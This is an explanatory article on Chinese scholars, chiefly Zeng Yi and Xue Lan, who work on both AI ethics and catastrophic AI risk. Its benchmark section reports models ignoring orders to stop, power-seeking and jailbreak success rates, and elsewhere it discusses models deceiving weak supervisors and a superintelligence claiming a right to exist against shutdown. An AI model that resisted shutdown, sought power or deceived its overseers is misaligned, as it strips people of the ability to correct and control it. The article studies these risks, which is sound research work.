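# Chinese scholars who work on both AI ethics and catastrophic AI risk

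## AI ethics, AI safety and the Chinese bodies that deal with them

People who study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) usually call their work *AI ethics* or *AI safety*. AI ethics covers fairness, privacy, dignity, responsibility and other moral questions that AI raises. Much of it concerns harm that is already happening, such as a hiring program that marks down women's applications. AI safety covers the ways AI systems can go dangerously wrong. Its best-known subject is catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, through misuse or the system's own behaviour.

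In the United States and Britain, AI ethics and AI safety researchers form two separate groups, and relations between them are often poor. A few prominent Chinese scholars work on both subjects. They advise on AI ethics, hold seats on United Nations bodies and sign warnings that advanced AI could escape human control. Whether these scholars show that China never had the same division depends on what the division was, what the Chinese words for "ethics" and "safety" cover, and which posts and statements we count.

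### The 2023 pause letter

The quarrel began before 2023, but one exchange that spring shows it well. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on extreme risks from powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said governments should make the laboratories stop if they did not do so quickly.

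To support the claim that AI poses profound risks, they cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied nine days later. Axbom (2023) quoted them that day calling the institute "longtermist", meaning that it gives great moral weight to the far future, and expressing dismay at how many computing professionals had signed. According to the summary of their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* on the website of DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, the harms of AI are "real and present", people and corporations cause them by deploying automated systems, and regulators should work on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

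According to DP Tribune's *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, the four supported several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks to tell real media from synthetic, and had proposed some of them first. They complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the recommendations.

Some people who work on ethics did sign the letter. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes the director of Harvard's ethics centre, a British professor of robot ethics, and Zeng Yi, a Beijing AI researcher listed under the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance.

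Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that dividing the debate into an ethics side and a safety side has always oversimplified it. They find the labels misleading too, because longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy, so "ethics" cannot belong to its critics alone, and a biased policing algorithm is a matter of safety to the people it harms. They do find real differences, the deepest of which is over how likely AI is to escape human control. One side expects this if the technology keeps advancing, while the other thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. Both sides, though, distrust AI companies and want stronger regulation.

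AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly publish separately, but few of their papers attack the other field. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. They also classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as "mixed", but this probably overstates the overlap, because they sorted papers by keywords and a single matching term could make an author mixed. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers by how far each took up the other field's ideas. They classed 95.4% as "disengagement" and found only 32 papers written to discredit the other field.

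A "camp" here means a group of researchers who have their own venues, collaborators and priorities, and who see another group as separate or as a rival.

### Anquan

Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao 2026) describes the trouble this causes engineers. Zhao borrows a short version of the distinction, in which safety means that a system does not harm its surroundings and security means that threats in the surroundings do not harm the system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a pedestrian has a safety problem, while one whose software an attacker has replaced has a security problem, which may then lead to a safety problem.

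Zhao's best example comes from Britain, where the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and crime. In the usual Chinese translation, the old and new names are identical. Zhao wants engineers to adopt a different word, *anbao* (安保), for security, but concedes that laws and standards have already fixed the older usage.

Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security", and they are not always consistent. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts many of China's technical standards for AI. The official English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) uses "safety". DataGuidance's *China* (2024), a news notice about the framework, uses "safety" in its headline and "Security" in its first sentence.

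*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur close together in AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* had more connections than any other term. It was linked most closely to "stability", with "testing" and "rights and interests" only just behind. The term linked most closely to "safety" was "health" in the European Union's texts and "robustness" in American ones. The Chinese result shows that *anquan* is a very broad word, and that political order is a large part of its meaning but not all of it.

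TC260, a cybersecurity committee, published the second version of its framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in it, including politically sensitive content, falling demand for labour, terrorists who learn to make weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. The framework covers subjects that American AI ethics researchers study as well as subjects that American AI safety researchers study.

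Analysts disagree about how much weight the catastrophic items carry. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, warned in July 2025 against reading Western concerns into the Chinese phrase "AI *anquan*". Colville cited official standards for generative AI that require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. The newsletter AI Safety in China likewise found that the country's first national AI security standards covered current harms but not frontier risks, which are those from the most capable general-purpose systems.

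But some texts point the other way. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) examined a major Communist Party decision of July 2024 that called for oversight of AI *anquan*. The drafters placed this clause in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, and covered AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan took *anquan* here to refer to large-scale threats to the public, though later official commentaries gave mixed signals. I see no contradiction between these findings, since they concern different documents. The word *anquan* doesn't by itself show which risks a text covers, so each text has to be checked for the risks it names.

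### Lunli

*Lunli* (伦理), the Chinese word for "ethics", has nearly as broad a meaning. In 2021 the national AI governance committee, which the Ministry of Science and Technology had set up two years earlier, issued six ethical norms for AI. One of them, as Sheehan points out, was to ensure that AI always remains under human control. In Britain or the United States, that norm would more likely appear in a document about safety.

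The rules on ethics review that ten government departments issued in April 2026 have the same mixture. Reviewers should look at human well-being, at fairness and justice, and at "controllability and trustworthiness", according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Some projects need a second review by a panel of experts, and China Electronics News lists three sorts:

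- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

Ethics review also covers political order. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In its introduction to the translation, CSET describes the reviewers' task as confirming that a technology neither endangers human lives nor undermines the Party-led social order.

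Chinese sources sometimes treat AI ethics as part of AI safety. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a Chinese classification of safety risks in which "ethical risks" are one class, alongside risks in cyberspace, in the physical world and to human cognition. In May 2026 TC260, a cybersecurity committee, published guidelines with both "ethics" and "safety" in the title. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026), a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, says they cover algorithmic bias, unfair pricing, intellectual property, and the protection of minors and the elderly. A Western reader would call almost all of this ethics.

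The reverse happened in Shanghai two months later, when Fudan University's institute for technology ethics and the human future published *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The report covers how risk changes, and how ethics should respond, in an age of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. An institution's name is therefore a poor guide to the risks its members study. A scholar at an "AI *anquan*" centre, for example, may work only on leaks of personal data such as phone numbers.

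### Four kinds of body

The scholars in question sit on bodies of four kinds, which differ in what membership reveals.

Chinese government expert committees, chiefly the national AI governance committee, advise ministries and draft principles or rules for them. Professors matter more in this work than they would in Washington. Sheehan notes that academics tend to fill China's advisory bodies, while technology executives are less inclined and less free to join public policy debates than their American counterparts.

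International groups of ethics experts work on moral principles for AI that many countries can accept. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, convened one such group to draft its recommendation on the ethics of AI.

UN advisory bodies have a wider remit. The Secretary-General appointed the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN Advisory Body) in October 2023, and the General Assembly appointed the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) in February 2026. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) introduces Brian Tse, founder of the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI, as part of the UN Advisory Body's consultative network, not as a member of the body.

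Dialogues and institutes on frontier risk deal most directly with extreme dangers. Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) since 2023. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that began work in February 2025, presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

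### What counts as a dual role

A scholar has a dual role if they hold a post on a body with an ethics mandate and have personally written, signed or said something specific about catastrophic AI risk. Membership of a frontier-risk institute does not meet the second condition on its own.

A UN seat alone doesn't count as evidence that a scholar works on either AI ethics or catastrophic AI risk. The UN's bodies deal with everything from inequality to extreme risk, so an appointment doesn't show what a scholar works on.

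General calls for "safe and controllable" AI do not count either. Chinese leaders have used similar phrases for years, and Sheehan judges from the context that they meant national security and sovereign control over AI more than the technical safety of the systems. A scholar may repeat the phrase out of concern about extinction or only because it is customary.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by MIRI, an American institute that warns about superintelligence, quotes two Chinese speakers on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders. Zeng Yi said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk to humans, a remark that counts as evidence of concern with catastrophic risk. Xue Lan, who chaired the national AI governance committee, said that international agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they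 should be. Because that remark does not address catastrophic risk, Xue's inclusion among scholars who work on both subjects has to rest on other evidence, such as co-authorship of a paper on extreme AI risks.

The test applies to individual sentences, so a scholar can fail it on one despite clearly passing on others. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) identifies Zeng by an ethics-centre title and quotes him as saying that the main obstacle to humans and AI coexisting lies in humans. That remark is too vague to pass the test on its own.

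A looser rule would include someone like the fictional Professor Lin. She directs a university centre for AI *anquan*, where her team studies data leaks. She sits on a city government's AI ethics committee and on the UN Scientific Panel, and last year she gave a speech in favour of safe and controllable AI.

| Entry on Lin's CV | Loose rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Director of an AI *anquan* centre | Catastrophic risk | Neither |
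| City AI ethics committee | Ethics | Ethics |
| UN Scientific Panel | Both | Neither |
| Speech on "safe and controllable" AI | Catastrophic risk | Neither |

Lin has never spoken about catastrophe, yet she qualifies for a dual role several times over under the loose rule. The strict rule gives her only an ethics role until she signs or says something specific about catastrophic risk. The choice of rule matters most for the UN row. If a seat there counts as both an ethics role and a safety role, every Chinese member of the two UN bodies has a dual role from the day of appointment, and the overlap exists only because of how the roles are counted.

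The strict rule will miss people who voice their fears only in closed meetings or in official language, and there may be many of them in China. Still, an undercount seems better than an overcount when the question is whether some scholars really do work on both AI ethics and catastrophic risk.

### Two explanations

If several Chinese scholars pass this test, there are two possible explanations, and both could be true. One is that China has no separate ethics and safety camps, so researchers there treat biased algorithms and uncontrollable machines as parts of one subject and move freely between them. The other is that officials and conference organisers keep choosing from the same short list of eminent, state-connected experts. The same names would then appear on ethics committees, UN bodies and warnings about extinction even if less famous Chinese researchers had split into camps.

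## Zeng Yi: from AI ethics principles to warnings of human extinction

Zeng Yi is the clearest example of a scholar who works on both AI ethics and catastrophic risk. He is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large state research organisation. In 2019 he led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and in 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. He also develops AI modelled on the brain. According to Business Chief's *These are the five most influential people in AI in Asia*, his long-term goal is a working model of brain-inspired artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

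His case counts against separate camps only if his ethics work and his warnings rest on the same reasoning.

### Appointments and institutes

Zeng took up AI ethics and the risks of AGI at about the same time. According to BrainCog Lab, the research group he runs, in 2018 he joined both a World Economic Forum council on values and ethics and the advisory board of a Cambridge project on kinds of AGI and their risks.

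That December, *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) compared sets of AI principles from companies, governments and academic groups by searching them for keywords. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* counts 27 sets and lists the ten terms the search began with, which include fairness, privacy, accountability, safety and AGI. A research centre of the Ministry of Science and Technology supported the study under a project on the social ethics of AI. So Zeng was already treating AGI as an ordinary topic in AI ethics.

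The Beijing AI Principles followed on 25 May 2019. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) names the bodies behind them: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Peking and Tsinghua universities, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an industry league that included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The full text, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance hosts as *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, has fifteen principles. Under these, developers should make systems as fair as possible and respect privacy and dignity, people affected by a system should give informed consent, and anyone deploying AI that could seriously harm employment should be cautious. Another principle calls for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race", and the last encourages continuous research on the risks of AGI and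 superintelligence.

That last principle would not meet the strict test for concern with catastrophic risk, because it does not specify the risks. But it appears in the same list as job losses and discrimination, and nothing in the text suggests that the drafters considered these separate kinds of concern. TechNode (2019) described the document as bland on the surface but said it moved the international discussion forward.

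Zeng quickly gained appointments after that. The table lists the main ones and the institutes he started; "by" marks a date when he already held the post.

| From | Post | Mandate | How Zeng came to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cambridge advisory board | Kinds of AGI and their risks | Appointed |
| 2019 | World Health Organization (WHO) expert group | Ethics and governance of AI in health | Appointed |
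| 2019 | National AI governance committee | Principles for responsible AI | Appointed |
| 2020 | UNESCO ad hoc expert group | Drafting the recommendation on AI ethics | Appointed |
| 2020 | AI sub-committee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee | Ethics of AI research and technology | Appointed |
| 2021 | Ethics committee for IT and AI, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Professional ethics within the academy | Appointed as chair |
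| By June 2023 | Center for Long-term AI | Long-term AI | Founding director |
| October 2023 | UN Advisory Body | The whole of AI governance | Appointed |
| By September 2024 | Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Safety and governance, including long-term risks | Founding dean |
| By April 2025 | Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | Safety risks of advanced AI | Founding director |

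Sources name these bodies differently. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* calls the national sub-committee the "AI Ethics Sub-Committee", while BrainCog Lab leaves "ethics" out of the sub-committee's name but includes it in the parent committee's. New America's *Translation* of the national AI governance committee's 2019 principles lists Zeng among the committee's members.

Ministries and international agencies gave Zeng nearly all of his ethics posts, while most of his roles in long-term or extreme risk are at organisations that he founded or was the first to lead. There are exceptions to both. Cambridge invited him to advise on AGI, and according to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he founded an ethics centre at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Still, these dates suggest that Zeng works on catastrophic risk at least partly on his own initiative.

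Zeng chose this work, but he founded Beijing-AISI with the city government's backing, not as a private think tank. Beijing Normal University, one of its partners, describes it as a research institution supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, with collaborators from several state universities and a group of companies. Its tasks range from safety assurance for industry to "forward-looking" research on long-term risks. The superalignment laboratory has a similar standing. The Institute of Automation leads it, and Peking University and Beijing Normal University take part, according to Beijing Normal University's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

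### The warnings of 2023

On 4 June 2023 the *Global Times*, a Party-run newspaper, published Zeng's essay on existential risk, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance also posted. In it he defends both the pause letter, which he had signed, and a one-sentence statement on extinction that scientists and company heads had signed that spring. He says neither aims to stop AI.

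The essay distinguishes two ways AI might end humanity. In the long term, a superintelligence might see people as people see ants and compete with them for resources. Zeng discusses this risk only briefly. He thinks researchers may be able to deal with it if they start now, and he considers the danger from "short-term AI" much more pressing. Today's systems process information without understanding it, so they make unpredictable mistakes. A system that does not understand life and death cannot recognize that an operation threatens human survival, and its operators may not notice in time either. AI could also exploit human weaknesses, namely hostility, prejudice and misunderstanding between people. Zeng also warns of autonomous weapons and synthetic disinformation, and proposes a Global AI Safety Committee open to all countries.

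Six weeks later he said much the same to the Security Council. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the 18 July meeting as the Council's first formal one on AI and a signature event of Britain's month as Council president. The other briefers were the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. The official record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security*, shows the British president of the meeting inviting Zeng, who did not speak for China, as an expert briefer.

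Most of the briefing was about war and diplomacy. Zeng said that AI must never decide directly to take human life and that humans must keep the final decision on nuclear weapons, according to the text published by the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). He opposed automated negotiation between states. He also objected to chatbots that say "I think", since there is no "I" in the model. He said that AI poses a risk of human extinction in the short term because people have found no protection against AI that exploits human weakness, and in the long term because "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He said that finding such reasons might take decades, and suggested that the Council set up a working group on both the short-term and long-term risks.

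These statements easily meet the strict test. MIRI quotes the extinction passage as a sign that Chinese experts share its worries. That is fair, but MIRI worries mainly about superintelligence, whereas Zeng had written in June that present-day AI was the more urgent threat.

His short-term argument is also the weaker of the two. It is easy to see how AI could worsen prejudice or how disinformation could start a riot, but much harder to see how either would kill everyone. The obvious missing step is a war between nuclear powers, which Zeng comes close to in the briefing, but he never sets out the sequence. He says the risk is almost impossible to predict, which may be true but is not a reason to think it large. The gap matters because the short-term argument is supposed to connect his ethics work to his fear of extinction. If prejudice can lead to catastrophe, his work on it also addresses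 catastrophic risk.

Zeng's interest in AGI came before his ethics posts, or at least no later. He joined the Cambridge board a year before the WHO group and two years before UNESCO's. His best-known warnings of extinction came in 2023, three or four years after those appointments. When officials picked him for ethics posts in 2019 and 2020, he was a brain-inspired AI researcher who had drafted a set of principles. In June 2019, China Daily quoted him as a member of the national committee, on deepfakes and on engineers who had no training in judging the social effects of their work.

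### How Zeng joins the two subjects

One link is the claim that AI learns its behavior from people. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, explain this in the terms of Wang Yangming, a Ming dynasty philosopher. An AI has neither good nor evil in it until training on human data introduces both. Developers then use human feedback to teach it which is which, but Zeng and colleagues doubt that a machine that understands nothing can really learn the difference.

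Zeng's favourite illustration is about ants. Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All* reports a November 2025 lecture in which he said that a chatbot asked about the relation between ants and people lists ways to use ants as medicine, in jam and as animal feed. The answer reflects how people habitually think about weaker creatures, and a superintelligence with the same habit would think that way about humans, who would be weaker than it. Zeng asked his audience whether, while worrying about what a super AI might do to them, they had ever thought of protecting ants.

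This is a real connection between ethics and safety, and a neater one than the argument from prejudice to extinction. On this view, an ethicist who studies stereotypes in training data and a safety researcher who fears a hostile superintelligence would be looking at the same cause. In the same session, Zeng complained that language models are culturally biased because 90% of their content is in English. But the connection covers only some of the danger. Asked about imminent threats, Zeng imagined an AI that is ordered to finish a huge computation whatever the consequences and eliminates people to get the computers. A badly specified goal would be enough to make that AI dangerous, even if it had learned nothing bad from humans.

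Zeng also links AI ethics to catastrophic risk by arguing that no AI from any country can currently ensure absolute safety. He said this in a September 2024 speech, which the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published as *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation*. He called for a move from patching known problems to studying the mechanisms that cause them, and for international work on present risks together with "potential catastrophic or existential risks". China Daily's *AI risk prevention and safety governance are not about countries competing* (2024) reports that he said the same month that every country faces risks it cannot fully foresee.

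This claim describes only the systems of 2024 and is far from a proof that safety is impossible in principle. The co-alignment paper goes a little further and says there would be "no guarantee" that superintelligence will live in harmony with people. Zeng draws the unusual conclusion that if control cannot be certain, humans should give a superintelligence reasons to treat them well, which may mean changing how humans behave.

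### Co-alignment, step by step

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want it to. *Superalignment* is the same task for systems much smarter than people. Zeng and colleagues begin by explaining why present methods would fail at it. Developers usually have people rate a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers they prefer. People cannot usefully rate work they do not understand, so the ratings become worthless once the system is far smarter than they are.

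Researchers have tried to get around this by using AI to help with the supervision, or by having a weak model train a strong one. In one experiment that Zeng and colleagues cite, a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4, and GPT-4 still showed much of its full ability. Zeng and colleagues worry about relying on this approach because a strong model may deceive a weak supervisor, and a true superintelligence may not keep learning from a weaker one.

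Their own proposal has an outer part and an inner part. The outer part is oversight, in which humans keep the final decision. Automated tools would look inside a system, find where its values differ from human ones and correct it. The rules would change as the system developed and as human values changed.

The inner part is the more distinctive. Zeng and colleagues want to build an AI that behaves well without anyone watching. They take their model from the evolution of morality in mammals, which on the account they follow began with care for offspring and spread outwards to mates, kin and strangers. The AI would go through a similar development:

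1. It acquires a sense of self: awareness of its body, its experience, its abilities and the effects of its actions on others.
2. It learns to tell itself apart from others and to infer what they think and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.
3. It comes to feel something of what others feel, by drawing on its own experience.
4. From this it develops moral intuitions, then moral reasoning, and finally acts for others' good unprompted.

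Neither part is enough alone. A machine that is good at inferring what people think can use that skill to help or deceive them, so it needs outside limits. A machine with only outside limits does not understand their purpose and will fail in cases nobody foresaw. Developers also have to instil a sense of self and empathy early, much as parents teach a child, while they can still control the system.

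The last step gives the paper its name. Zeng and colleagues see no reason why a superintelligence should keep conventional human values, and they expect it to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. People would have to change too, and the two sides would work out shared values for what they call a "symbiotic society". Their initial principles are that humans should respect life and the privacy of AI, AI should be altruistic and safe, and both should trust each other. The symbiotic society would fail if either side failed.

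The main objection to co-alignment is that it removes the standard for telling whether alignment has failed. If human values are fixed, even roughly, an AI that drifts away from them is misaligned, and its makers can try to correct it. Once the AI helps to rewrite the values, drift can be mistaken for moral progress. A superintelligence would presumably be very persuasive, and it could talk people into handing over most of their decisions and feeling that this is right. Zeng and colleagues give no test for whether that outcome would be a success or a catastrophe.

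The outer part of the plan would protect against this only if the AI chose to respect its "inviolable red lines", such as human safety, because the paper starts from the claim that human oversight will fail against a superintelligence. That choice would depend entirely on the inner part, and empathy is an unreliable safeguard. Humans have a sense of self, theory of mind and plenty of fellow feeling, but they still treat ants badly, as Zeng's own lecture describes.

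The paper also contains a tension over whose interests come first. Zeng and colleagues hope that superintelligence will stay "fundamentally human-centric", but on the same page they expect it to improve on the human-centric value system. Improving on that system may be compatible with humility and respect for humanity, but someone has to decide what happens when they conflict. The paper offers a roadmap and reports no new experiments. It cites earlier studies, some from their own group, in which simple agents put others' interests ahead of their own, but those results are far from being evidence about superintelligence.

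### ForesightSafety Bench

The outer part of co-alignment needs automated tests that show where a system goes wrong. In February 2026, Zeng's group published a large set of such tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), with Zeng as a corresponding author. It sorts AI threats into 20 groups and 94 narrower classes, and tests 22 models on them.

The classes fall into three tiers. The "fundamental" tier covers privacy violations, hate speech, misinformation, help with crime, self-harm and sexual content. It also includes a group on autonomous agents, with a test of whether a system stops when a person tells it to. The "extended" tier covers robots, scientific misuse, manipulation and deception, environmental damage, and catastrophic and existential risks. The "industrial" tier covers eight fields of use, including medicine, finance, law and employment.

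Most present harms are therefore in the fundamental tier, at the base, and most forms of losing control of AI are one level up, in the catastrophic tier. But both tiers mix ethics and safety concerns. Ignoring an order to stop, a classic worry of safety researchers, is in the fundamental tier with insults and stereotypes. The catastrophic tier includes self-replication, power-seeking and weapons of mass destruction, but also "loss of human agency", meaning that people rely on AI so heavily that they stop thinking for themselves. Many Western ethicists would call that a present harm.

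For most classes, the researchers give a model a prompt or scenario and calculate the share of responses that are unsafe. In several groups, including the catastrophic one, another model, GPT-4o, grades the responses. Some tests add jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. The percentages below are shares of unsafe responses, so lower is better.

| Model | Harmful content, plain prompts | Ignoring an order to stop | Loss of control and power-seeking | Average, all catastrophic classes |
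|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | not reported | 100.0 | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2.3 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 100.0 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 33.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 93.3 | 67.5 |

In tests on present harms without jailbreaks, 17 of the 18 models that Tong and colleagues report on gave harmful content less than 5% of the time. Jailbreaks raised that rate for some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 4.3% to 33.1%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed close to zero. On catastrophic risks, half of the 22 models averaged above 50% even without a jailbreak. The worst category was loss of human agency, where 17 models scored above 80%.

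Tong and colleagues attribute the difference to time, since companies have trained their models against hate speech and privacy leaks for years, while tests for power-seeking are new. This explanation is plausible, and it implies that a model's good record on present harms is weak evidence that it is safe in other ways. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was nearly perfect on harmful content but gave unsafe answers to half of the questions on loss of control.

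Some of the results are odd and call for caution. GPT-5.2 never gave a power-seeking answer and never stopped when ordered to, while Doubao-Seed-1.8 did nearly the opposite. Both tests are meant to measure whether people can keep control of a system, so their results should agree more closely. One possible reason they don't is that the power-seeking test uses questions about scenarios, while the stopping test uses a long task, and a model's answers about what it would do are weak evidence of what it does. An even stranger result came from the science tests, where Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers to 24.8% of plain prompts but only 1.6% of prompts with a jailbreak. Tong and colleagues suggest that ordinary scientific questions can work as accidental jailbreaks, but faulty marking would also explain the result.

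The scores give a rough picture of models that were current in early 2026. The classification is more useful for understanding how Zeng's two subjects relate, because it puts hate speech and the off switch in the same tier. A group that saw ethics and safety as rival fields probably would not have done that.

### One programme or two kinds of work

There is a fairly good case that these projects form a single programme, since they share people and ideas. Enmeng Lu co-wrote the 2018 comparison of ethics codes, the co-alignment paper and the benchmark. The Beijing AI Principles included "Optimizing Symbiosis" in 2019, six years before co-alignment made symbiosis the aim of the whole field. Zeng also connects the two subjects by arguing that AI will treat people according to what it learns from them.

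Zeng's ethics work and his work on catastrophic risk are only loosely connected, however. Much of the ethics work would be the same if nobody had thought of superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a set of principles hosted by the centre he directs, warns against children's blind faith in AI and obsession with it, and the WHO group deals with health care. None of the benchmark's seven catastrophic classes measures empathy or a sense of self, the qualities on which co-alignment depends. The benchmark and co-alignment may even conflict, because an AI with a self and a right to exist might well object to being shut down. The benchmark counts resistance to shutdown as a step towards catastrophe, whereas the co-alignment paper predicts that an advanced AI will claim a right to exist and argues that humans should take such claims seriously.

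On balance, Zeng's work on AI ethics and catastrophic risk is one programme, whose two parts share a philosophy and staff but rather few methods. The benchmark lists Beijing-AISI, the superalignment laboratory, BrainCog Lab and Long-term AI as separate affiliations, but Zeng leads or founded all four, and many of the authors belong to several. They are effectively one group, so it would be a mistake to count them as four Chinese institutions that combine ethics with catastrophic risk.

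## Xue Lan: chair of China's AI governance committee and co-author on extreme AI risks

Xue Lan came to AI from public administration. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he later headed the School of Public Policy and Management. He is now dean of Schwarzman College, a master's college at Tsinghua, and his profile there lists his fields as global governance, crisis management, and policy on science and innovation. He also directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and is a counsellor of the State Council, China's cabinet. His UN posts concern public administration, sustainable development and the internet.

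Xue easily meets the strict test for a dual role. He chairs the national AI governance committee, which wrote ethical norms for AI in 2021, and he co-wrote a paper with 24 others warning that AI could lead to human extinction. It is less clear how closely the two are connected. His case is strong evidence that AI ethics and catastrophic risk are not separate camps if the committee already feared losing control of AI when it wrote about fairness and privacy, but weaker evidence if he took up catastrophic risk later and for other reasons.

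### The national AI governance committee

The Ministry of Science and Technology set up the committee in early 2019. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, dates it to February and gives its purpose as dealing with the legal and ethical issues of AI. New America puts the founding in March and reports that Xue described the job as researching policy recommendations and finding areas for international cooperation. Translations of the committee's name vary. China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence".

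New America's June 2019 list has seven members: Xue, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes facial-recognition software. Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, described the members as experts from universities and research institutions, which leaves out the two from industry. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who was not on the list, reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

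At least three of the seven have since signed or co-written warnings about catastrophe. Xue and Gao co-wrote the paper on extreme risks, and Zeng signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. That is a high share for a ministry's ethics committee, though the list is short and seven years old.

The committee's documents have little legal force. CSET, a research centre, points out in a note to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the committee did not specify how the norms would be enforced or mention any punishment for breaking them. AGORA, an American database of AI policy documents, lists the norms as having "not been enacted" in its entry, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

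Such documents can still matter if the people who write later rules reuse their wording, as seems to have happened here. Three of the six headings in the 2021 norms are human welfare, fairness and justice, and controllability and trustworthiness. The ethics review rules of April 2026 require reviewers to look at almost exactly these three things. The ten departments behind those rules may have borrowed from the committee, or both may have drawn on stock official language.

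### Fairness, privacy and control in the committee's documents

The committee published its eight Governance Principles on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing AI Principles. The Ethical Norms followed on 25 September 2021, with six basic requirements for everyone and 18 more for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI. Both documents discuss fairness and privacy at some length and control more briefly.

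| Subject | 2019 principles | 2021 norms, basic requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Eliminate bias and discrimination from data collection through to use | Share AI's benefits fairly; give vulnerable groups alternatives where necessary |
| Privacy | People may know, choose and revoke their authorisation | Handle personal data with consent; no theft, tampering or leaks |
| Control | Make systems more transparent, reliable and controllable | People may refuse an AI service, leave it or shut it down; AI stays under human control |
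| Responsibility | Developers, users and others share it | Humans bear it in the end |
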